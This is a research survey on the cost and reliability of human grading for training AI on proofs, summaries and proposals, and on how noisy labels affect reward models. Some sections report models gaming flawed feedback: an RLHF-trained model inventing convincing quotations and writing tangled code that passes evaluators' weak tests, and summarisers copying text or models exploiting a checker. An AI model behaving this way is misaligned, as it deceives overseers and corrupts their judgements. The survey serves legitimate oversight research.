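Teams rarely publish what they paid graders. One exception is *NATURALPROVER* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022), from a time when language models could barely write a proof of more than a few steps. The team trained a version of GPT-3 to write short proofs and recruited 15 mathematics students at the University of Washington, from undergraduates to doctoral students, to judge them. The students earned $1 per proof plus $0.40 per step, and $40 for attending a training session, with a guaranteed minimum of $20 an hour. The evaluation cost about $5,000 in total.

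A five-step proof therefore paid $3, equal to nine minutes' work at the team's guaranteed minimum wage. A student who finished in three minutes would earn $60 an hour, so paying by the piece rewards skimming. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but gives the developer less control over the total cost.

To make the task as easy as possible, the team chose theorems whose proofs its own members could sketch after seeing the title, showed the students a correct proof first, and let them skip anything they didn't understand. The students still agreed little, scoring 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By the same kind of calculation, the judges of the Open Proof Corpus would score about 0.80. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, 0.24 corresponds to 62% agreement, and random mistakes that caused this much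 disagreement would make a project need about four times as many labels.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the students answered many questions about each proof, including whether it would be useful to someone trying to prove the theorem, which is partly a matter of taste. But they also agreed relatively little on overall correctness, which they rated from 0 to 5. The Open Proof Corpus used more experienced judges and simpler questions, and its instructions were first tested on 300 proofs. A developer probably needs all of this to get labels that agree 90% of the time, and it adds costs that the time per proof doesn't include.

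Reference solutions can contain errors too. Welleck and colleagues took their theorems from the website ProofWiki and noticed an error in its proof that an even integer plus 5 is odd.

At $100 an hour, the two and a half hours of grading per solution in Hard2Verify would cost $250. That is near the bottom of the range of prices Barber and Denain report for a training task with an automatic grader, but a lab would have to pay it again for every new proof.

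### Mathematicians with different standards

Research on how mathematicians read proofs suggests that when graders disagree, it is not always because somebody made a mistake.

Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. The mathematicians sometimes built a rigorous argument of their own for a doubtful step, sometimes reasoned informally, and sometimes tried examples, rather than simply checking each line against the rules of logic. They also checked differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof.

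This habit makes sense among people, because an expert who skips a step can probably fill it in, while a student may have skipped it because they couldn't do it. But it gives no clear guidance for a language model, which can write like an expert and still make a student's mistakes. The Open Proof Corpus addressed this with a rule. Because the prompt had told the models not to skip steps or call them trivial, the judge was to assume that a model that did so did not know how to derive the step.

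Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though the mathematics was far below their level. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it usually stood by their verdict after reading a reason other mathematicians gave for rejecting it.

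That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle disagreements by discussion, because these mathematicians had seen the objection and did not think it mattered. A judge who has overlooked a sign error will normally concede once a colleague points it out, but these mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. More time or a third reader would not show which side is right, so the developer has to choose a standard and write it down.

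The projects chose very different grading rules. A proof with one small, easily fixed arithmetic slip can pass in the Open Proof Corpus, while Hard2Verify fails the step containing the slip and every later step that relies on it. Both rules are reasonable, but a developer who pooled the two sets of labels would train a reward model to both accept and reject the same kind of proof, and the high agreement within each project would not reveal the conflict.

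### The proofs that nobody graded

Each project also avoided some of the hardest proofs to judge. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus could abstain when they lacked the expertise or found a solution too convoluted. Pandit and colleagues removed solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. Welleck and colleagues picked theorems they already knew well. These choices were sensible for building a dataset, but they make grading look faster and more consistent than it would be for a developer who has to label whatever the policy writes.

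The problems also had known solutions. About 84% of those in the Open Proof Corpus were at high-school level, and even the university problems that Gonzalez and colleagues used came from textbooks and qualifying exams. A labeller who has an official solution knows that the statement is true, roughly how long a proof should be, and which step is difficult. If the official solution takes two pages and depends on a clever construction, and the model's proof has no similar construction, the labeller has good reason to be suspicious before reading the proof closely.

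A reader checking a new research result has none of these clues. The theorem may be false, in which case every proof of it is wrong, and the reader may have to learn much of the field before judging whether a lemma is plausible. Two and a half hours is a long time to spend on a contest solution, but it is probably closer to the minimum for a research proof of the same length.

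## Records of judging summaries, long texts and research proposals by hand

Judging a summary takes little expertise but a lot of reading. A person can read a 30-word summary in ten seconds, but they have to read the source to check whether the summary is accurate and includes everything important. Even then, they can't look for an invalid step as they could in a proof, and there is no agreed test for choosing between a summary that covers more of the source and one that gets every detail right.

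### Labellers who rewarded copying

OpenAI ran into this problem in an early use of RLHF on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four outputs, which spread the time spent reading each source over more outputs.

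The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with Scale's labellers on only 46% of the Reddit summaries and 38% of the cheerful continuations. If each set of four has one best output, and anyone who misses it is equally likely to pick any of the other three, these rates imply that the researchers picked the best output about 76% of the time, while the labellers picked it 56% of the time for summaries and 44% for continuations.

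Training went better for the continuations than for the summaries, although these figures suggest it should have gone worse. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's nearly nine times out of ten, and 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement. For summaries the team bought 60,000 labels, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these copied summaries even to ones that people had written. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

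Labellers' disagreements over cheerful continuations probably varied enough to average out, but when many labellers share a shortcut, their labels push the model in one direction. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing the model with the same group of labellers is "perilous", because people who rewarded a shortcut in training will reward it again in the test.

### 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries

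A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI tried again and supervised its labellers much more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The posts were at most about 400 words long and the summaries at most about 35, so at those lengths the post made up over 80% of the reading.

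The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers, then wrote instructions for the rest. Recruits went through paid training, in which they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. Before opening a post, a labeller had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, because an ambiguous phrase is easy to miss once you have read the post. The team drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement, and dismissed the weakest performers.

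The training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each comparison took roughly two to five minutes. The agreement rates were still modest:

| Who made the same choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two labellers | 72% |
| A labeller and a researcher | about 73% |
| Two researchers, hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Two researchers, easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Two researchers, after discussing the pairs | about 95% |

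On the pairs that researchers had labelled most, contract labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Using researchers instead of contractors would therefore probably not have improved the labels much.

One of the hard pairs summarised a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she worried about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, which covered more of the post but misstated what she wrote. The other mentioned only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. An eighth vote would not show which summary is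 better. Labellers were told to give most weight to capturing the essence of a post, but also that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another.

Some of the improvement to 95% agreement must have come from one researcher pointing out a detail that another had missed. But people also persuade each other when they talk, so their opinions after a discussion are no longer independent. The formula for independent mistakes would give an error rate below 3%, but it can't be relied on here.

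### One label each for three pairs

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether voting helped, using pairs that enough labellers had judged. A single label agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels agreed 77% of the time. If everyone's mistakes were independent, the agreement rates in the table would predict a rise to about 79%, so most of the labellers' mistakes seem to have been random.

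The team nevertheless usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs. With agreement rate a, the signal strength is 2a − 1, which is 0.44 for one label and 0.54 for a majority of three. The number of labels a project needs is inversely proportional to the square of the signal strength, so a majority label is worth (0.54/0.44)², or about 1.5 single labels, but costs as much as three. Spending the same money on single labels for three different pairs therefore gives the reward model about twice as much information.

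The team's other attempts to clean the data failed, probably for the same reason. Labels that labellers were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model still did better with them than without them. Leaving out the labellers with the lowest agreement rates did not help either.

Collecting several labels on the same item makes more sense when a developer needs the right answer about that item. In some of their final tests, Ziegler and colleagues counted a model as better only if a majority of three labellers preferred its output. Several labels could similarly help a developer decide whether a particular proof is good enough to train on, because labels on other proofs won't reveal a flaw in that one.

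### Tests that don't rely on agreement

A developer can look for mistakes that labellers share by building pairs with a known answer. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to existing summaries, then asked other labellers to choose between the old and new versions without knowing which was which. The second group picked the improved version 86% of the time, but the rate was 89% when the edit made the summary longer and only 76% when it made it shorter. The edits that shortened summaries may have been smaller improvements, but labellers may also favour length. Measuring how often labellers agree would not reveal that bias if they all had it.

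Reference answers are a less reliable way to check labellers. On news articles, the labellers scored the first three sentences of an article higher than the reference summary, which came from highlights on the news site. The researchers suspected a mistake and reviewed the 20 cases in which labellers had preferred the opening sentences most strongly. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. A developer who scored the labellers against the references would have penalised them for reasonable judgements.

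Reading 20 news articles takes an afternoon at most. Reviewing 20 disputed proofs would take 50 hours at Hard2Verify's rate of two and a half hours per proof.

### Reading the novel first

This kind of labelling quickly becomes unaffordable as sources get longer. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes six hours and 40 minutes to read, while two 500-word summaries of it take four minutes. If every comparison required a fresh reading of the novel, labelling a dataset as large as the Reddit one would take about 430,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $8.6 million, even though the work requires no special qualifications.

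Searching the text would speed up some of the checking. A labeller who doubts that a character dies in Paris can look it up without reading the whole book. But they can't use search to discover that a summary has left out the subplot that explains the ending, because they would have to know about the subplot to search for it.

Each labeller could instead judge ten pairs of summaries after one reading, which would cut the cost nearly tenfold. The labels would then cover a tenth as many books, and a labeller who misunderstood the plot would bring that misunderstanding to all ten judgements. A developer could also hire people who have already read the book. This is easiest for famous books, but a model's training data probably includes plenty of discussion of them, so a good summary wouldn't show that the model can summarise an unfamiliar text. OpenAI's later work on books made a larger saving,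 about fiftyfold, by having people judge summaries of short passages.

### Ninety hours for 92 pairs of research proposals

Even a short research proposal can be hard to judge, because its value depends on what would happen if somebody did the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models predict experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety experiments. They first had to collect preferences that other researchers would share.

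Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field took part. An AI model wrote 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They had 90 minutes to judge a batch of 15 proposals alone, then an hour to discuss the batch in pairs and revise their scores. That is ten minutes per proposal for each researcher, or about 90 hours in total. The project produced 92 usable comparisons, so each took about an hour of expert time.

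Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, which avoids the problem with the 95% figure for Reddit summaries. The table shows how often they agreed, grouped by how confident the first researcher felt.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
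| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the judgements were no more consistent than coin flips, both before and after discussion. Only the confident judgements seem to have improved, from 59% to 68%, but chance could explain that rise, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Discussing a proposal may make two researchers agree more with each other but not with a third.

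Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers' scores agree with these labels 77% of the time. That figure is weak evidence about proposals in general, because the selection removed the close calls that make up most of the work. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test depends heavily on that person's taste.

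A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that ten minutes per proposal is too little to form a considered opinion. Recordings of the discussions partly support this. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably resolve many of these. But another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Those disagreements could remain even if both researchers spent a week on the proposal.

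The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at a low one. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

A low score could mean that a model judges badly or only that it judges differently from ten particular people. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of bad judgement that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Swapping the order of two proposals, which has no bearing on their quality, changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions to ignore this.

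Agreement rates among the human researchers can't show who is right, since people who agree may only share an assumption. A laboratory could find out more by carrying out both proposals. The researchers were judging ideas for a fellowship in which two people work on a project for four months, with a computing budget of at least $60,000. Testing one pair of proposals this way would take 16 person-months of labour, and if a project failed, people could still disagree about whether the idea or the execution was to blame.

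## Experiments on what unreliable labels do to trained models

To measure how much labelling mistakes harm a trained model, researchers randomly swap the preferred and rejected answers in a known share of comparisons, then train on the result. Reward models still do surprisingly well on the usual test, which is how often they pick the answer that people preferred. But that test misses some of the damage, and random swaps are milder than the mistakes people make on proofs.

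### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped up to half the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot replies, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it fell by 4.5 points. The average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of the labels swapped. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

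Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks higher, so this fits the earlier calculation from *ROPO*, in which randomly swapped labels shrink the better answer's lead but leave it ranked higher.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found the same pattern in four datasets and in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy held up until the researchers swapped 30% to 40% of the labels, while the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. With 30% swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Keeping 79% can mean doing little better than chance, because if a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing would keep 71% of it.

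In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.3% on a standard test when trained on clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary, and 53.2% when all of them were. Guessing scores 50%, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing when half the labels were arbitrary.

Mistakes in the test labels can also hide damage. Anthropic's researchers agreed with only about 63% of the labels in the dataset Wu used. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, the usual formula would put the error rate near 25%, and a 4.5-point drop on such a test would be a drop of about nine points with perfect labels. This probably exaggerates the effect, because much of the disagreement over chat replies is about taste. For proofs, though, a developer would need a small, very carefully graded test set to know how good a reward model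 is, even if the training labels were quick and cheap.

### Close calls

Real labellers make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart, rather than at random, and reward models are also less accurate on those pairs. When Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), it asked labellers how much better the chosen answer was. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and their accuracy fell steadily as the answers got closer in quality.

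| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Some of the decline comes from the labellers, who also agreed less often on similar answers. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving a chatbot. That is reasonable for chat, where picking the slightly worse of two good replies does little harm. But a fatally flawed proof can look almost identical to a correct one, so a reward model that is accurate only on obvious differences would be of little use for proofs.

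Wu tested how much damage concentrated mistakes do by selectively swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. After the small-gap swaps, the smaller model disagreed with its cleanly trained counterpart on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random (44%). This is surprising, because one would expect reversing the most obvious pairs to do the most harm. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. If this holds for larger models, the random-swap experiments understate the damage for proofs, where the mistakes would mostly fall on close pairs.

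A developer might therefore be tempted to train only on pairs that everyone agrees about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this with the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They used pairs that more than one labeller had judged. One pair, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, had split 22 votes evenly, while another had received 22 votes to none. From pairs like these they built four training sets of 2,000:

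- the pairs with the highest agreement
- the pairs with the lowest agreement
- a mixture with the same spread of agreement as the original data
- a random sample

The mixture produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement pairs produced clearly the least accurate one. Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summarising model. The mixture again did best, and the lowest-agreement set did worst. The highest-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three measures, even though its reward model had been fairly accurate. All three measures count words and phrases shared with a reference summary, and no person judged the results.

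Gooding and Mansoor suspect that reward models learn superficial features from easy pairs. When a vote is unanimous, one summary is often plainly bad, so a reward model can learn to reject broken grammar without learning what makes a good summary. Their comparison with expert ratings supports this only in part. The reward model trained on the mixture agreed with the experts more on structure and choice of content than the one trained on high-agreement pairs. But the high-agreement model did better on factual consistency with the source, which is hardly a surface feature and is the quality closest to correctness in a proof. Its correlation with the experts there was 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the mixture model.

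They recommend generating easy comparisons automatically and saving people for the difficult ones. This fits the earlier finding by Stiennon and colleagues that labels were worth keeping even when labellers were unsure of them. The advice may apply even more strongly to proofs. A vote of 11 to 11 on two summaries may mean that neither is better, whereas a split vote on whether a proof is valid often means that somebody missed a flaw. Once an expert has found the flaw, that pair could teach the reward model a great deal. But the developer would be sending the expert only the proofs that take longest to check.

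### From the reward model to the policy

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that training a policy amplifies label errors because it pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

Wu tested a mild form of this. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. The reward model trained on unswapped labels served as the judge. When the replies were picked by a reward model trained on unswapped labels, the judge's score improved by 0.335. Swapping half the labels leaves them with no information, and picking with the reward model trained on those labels brought no improvement. That model's own scores still rose as it chose from more replies, so a developer who watched only those scores would have believed that quality was improving. Its scores also tended to follow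 the length of the reply.

The effect is easier to see when training doesn't use a reward model. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program rewarded math solutions whose final answer matched an answer key, and the researchers put wrong answers in the key. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and even 20% to 30% caused a measurable loss. With an entirely wrong key, accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school contest, was 11.4% lower than with a clean key. With half the key wrong, improved training algorithms still finished 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary training on clean data.

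This is consistent with the equation from Rad and colleagues, which predicts that errors in verdicts only slow training down, because the equation assumes that correct solutions pass more often than wrong ones. That assumption is false for any problem whose answer in the key is wrong, since every correct solution fails and only solutions that reach the key's wrong answer pass. A person who misunderstands a problem, or trusts a faulty official solution, could similarly misgrade all 64 of a model's attempts at it.

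### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Over-optimisation can occur even if every label is right, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and is never exact. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that more comparisons help, but the benefit grows extremely slowly. They used a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

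Measuring true quality throughout training would take far too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a policy against each one, scoring the policy's answers with the gold model throughout.

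They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average value of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own answers, the same quantity that InstructGPT's penalty charges for. When the policy simply wrote n answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, true quality followed

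R(d) = d (α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. The two constants differ between the methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where quality is α²/(4β) above its starting value. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak 1.25 units up at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole gain would be gone. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as far away and twice as high. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

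Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also raised the peak and reduced the later decline, though not according to a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so a developer can't replace missing labels with extra computing. The penalty for drifting away from the original model worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the peak.

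Gao and colleagues also estimated how much fresh labels would help. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout, final quality is βd log k higher than with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 0.69βd, but doubles the labelling cost.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. In the simplest version of their theory, the improvement in average quality cannot exceed

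σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2M) } )

where σ is the spread in quality among the original model's answers and K is the divergence the developer allows. The reasoning behind the second term is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels cannot help a policy do better than find the best of those, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log 2M) above average.

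In their experiment, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak rose in line with the square root of log M, and the fit remained good when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. By the formula, the peak with 300,000 comparisons is only 37% higher than with 600. The measured gains may have grown faster than that, because the fitted curve had a free starting point.

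For proofs, this favours buying fewer, better labels. At the speed of Hard2Verify's annotators, 50,000 comparisons cost $25 million. Doubling the number of comparisons would cost another $25 million and raise the theoretical ceiling by 3%. A developer with few labels should also stop optimising sooner, since the divergence worth allowing grows in proportion to log M.

But neither experiment includes a labeller who is fooled. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out cases where a label misstates what people want, because the gold model is right by definition. An experiment needs real people and a separate record of the truth to detect the effect of such labels.

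### Answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how unreliable labels affect trained models. The results are striking, but later critics have found serious problems with the setup.

In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and a general one built from the preferences of chatbot users. The other task was competitive programming. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for it, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

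For the evaluation, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computing and engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training. The true answers came from people who worked without time limits.

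Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that passed | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

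The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before, spending slightly longer on programs and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions, so the evaluators relied more on their tests and less on reading the code. In one case, the evaluator could see that the original model's program had missed a condition. The trained model's program was worse, passing 33% of the official tests against 58%, but it passed all three tests that the evaluator wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and stopped contradicting itself.

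To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct outputs. Accuracy improved, and false passes increased far less than with the flawed rewards.

The evaluators may have had too little time. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, five times what they had. Even before the models' RLHF training, the evaluators were wrong on over 40% of questions with only two possible answers. Wen and colleagues recruited them as experts, but the programmers were still students, and the models had only 7 billion parameters. These limits are reasons to doubt the exact percentages. However, people sometimes label proofs in similar haste, like the undergraduates who spent about three minutes on each olympiad proof. A stronger model would also probably write more convincing errors, so newer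 models might not reduce the effect.

The training setup raises a more serious doubt. The programming reward used only two easy tests and no human labels, so it was very easy to exploit. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as training inputs, but not the passage. If the model had to answer without the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and inventing evidence was an obvious way to earn more reward. Some of the model's published arguments use details from the passages, so the list may be incomplete.

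In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After examining the code, they concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that these bugs might explain much of the result. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the forum version of the review, they call their evidence "not comprehensive" and doubt that much can be learned about ordinary RLHF from the original findings.

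Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore poor evidence of how often RLHF teaches models to mislead people. There is better evidence that models learn to exploit flaws in the feedback they are trained on. OpenAI's early summariser learned to copy whole sentences because labellers rewarded copying, and in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, nearly every remaining wrong answer eventually exploited the checker's weakness. Neither result depends on the disputed code, but the experiments didn't involve people judging long arguments.

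### Confident wording

A model can also gain approval through tone, which is much easier to change than the quality of an argument. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for comparison. The crowdworkers missed errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from other crowdworkers, although some of the assertive answers may have been better.

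The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in many other ways.

Their experiments also complicate Coyne's advice to ask about correctness and style separately. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a question with an answer to a different one. The crowdworkers rightly called the answer irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed and the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. A general impression of an answer can therefore influence how people rate a specific quality. In a proof, a policy can easily add a phrase like "it clearly follows", and a grader in a hurry may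 well give it some weight.

Written explanations are only a partial safeguard. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between two short chatbot replies and then explain their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the next page secretly showed the rejected reply as if the person had chosen it. Participants objected to only 9% of these swaps, and in 21% of the swapped trials they praised features of the reply they had rejected. The replies were at most 500 characters long and participants had little reason to remember them, so a mathematician who has spent an hour on a proof would probably notice a swapped verdict. A colleague can also easily check an explanation that names a false step. But a grader who accepts a proof has no such step to name, and can write "the argument is rigorous and complete" just as easily when the proof is flawed.

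None of these experiments trained a reward model on experts' comparisons of complete proofs. Labelling 2,000 pairs, roughly the minimum in Gao and colleagues' results, would mean grading 4,000 proofs, which would cost $1 million at two and a half hours per proof and $100 an hour. Labelling the same proofs quickly as well would add comparatively little to the cost, and would show how much worse a model becomes when it learns from rushed labels. For a cheaper version, researchers could insert errors into proofs known to be correct, though people may notice inserted errors more easily than the ones a policy learns to make.

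## Experiments in which AI helps the human evaluator

People miss flaws in long outputs, so several research teams have given them AI assistants to help find them. Some assistants write a critique, which lists possible flaws for the person to check. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides in front of the person. Critiques have made people more thorough, and debate could in theory let them settle questions far beyond what they can check. But people with AI help have seldom judged better than the AI did alone, so it isn't obvious what the person adds.

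### Checking a flaw instead of finding one

Leike's proposal relies on flaws being easier for people to confirm than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, explain this advantage by analogy with computational complexity theory. People who write example answers can teach a model only what they can do themselves, whereas people who judge answers can teach it anything they can check. People who judge critiques can teach it still more, because they only have to recognise a flaw after a model has pointed it out.

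A team at OpenAI collected questions about short stories and articles, had a model answer them, and paid labellers to write down what was wrong with the answers. One answer, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in the video game Minecraft. The team then trained the model to imitate more than 15,000 of these critiques. Labellers also marked which of the model's own critiques were helpful, and the team trained the model to predict this so that it could show its best critiques first.

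In the main test, labellers listed every flaw they could find in answers about longer passages, with no time limit. Those who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They might have accepted false criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also used answers in which another labeller had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The answer's author considered 71% of their criticisms valid when they had help and 73% when they didn't.

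AI help made people more thorough but not faster. In an earlier trial, labellers found 1.31 flaws per answer with eight critiques and 0.74 without them, and took about 6.3 minutes per answer either way.

RLHF usually needs comparisons rather than lists of flaws, and the results for comparisons were weaker. Critiques sped up comparisons. To measure accuracy, the team treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the truth. By this measure, critiques written by people made a single labeller significantly more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was within the margin of error. An assisted labeller also gets no credit under this measure for noticing a flaw that all five others overlooked, which is the most important case for proofs.

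Another limit is that a model may recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this gap on the summarising task, and larger models did not clearly narrow it. The researchers were unsure whether it would close completely even for checking a mathematical proof.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques program code. OpenAI trained it using RLHF on contractors' comparisons of critiques.

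A contractor comparing two critiques may not notice that both have missed the worst bug. So contractors first planted a subtle bug in code that ChatGPT had written, and described it as if they had caught it in a review. The team asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code, already knowing about a bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

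McAleese and colleagues also had contractors review code by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review, roughly as long as Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent on a proof. CriticGPT still caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than planted ones, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

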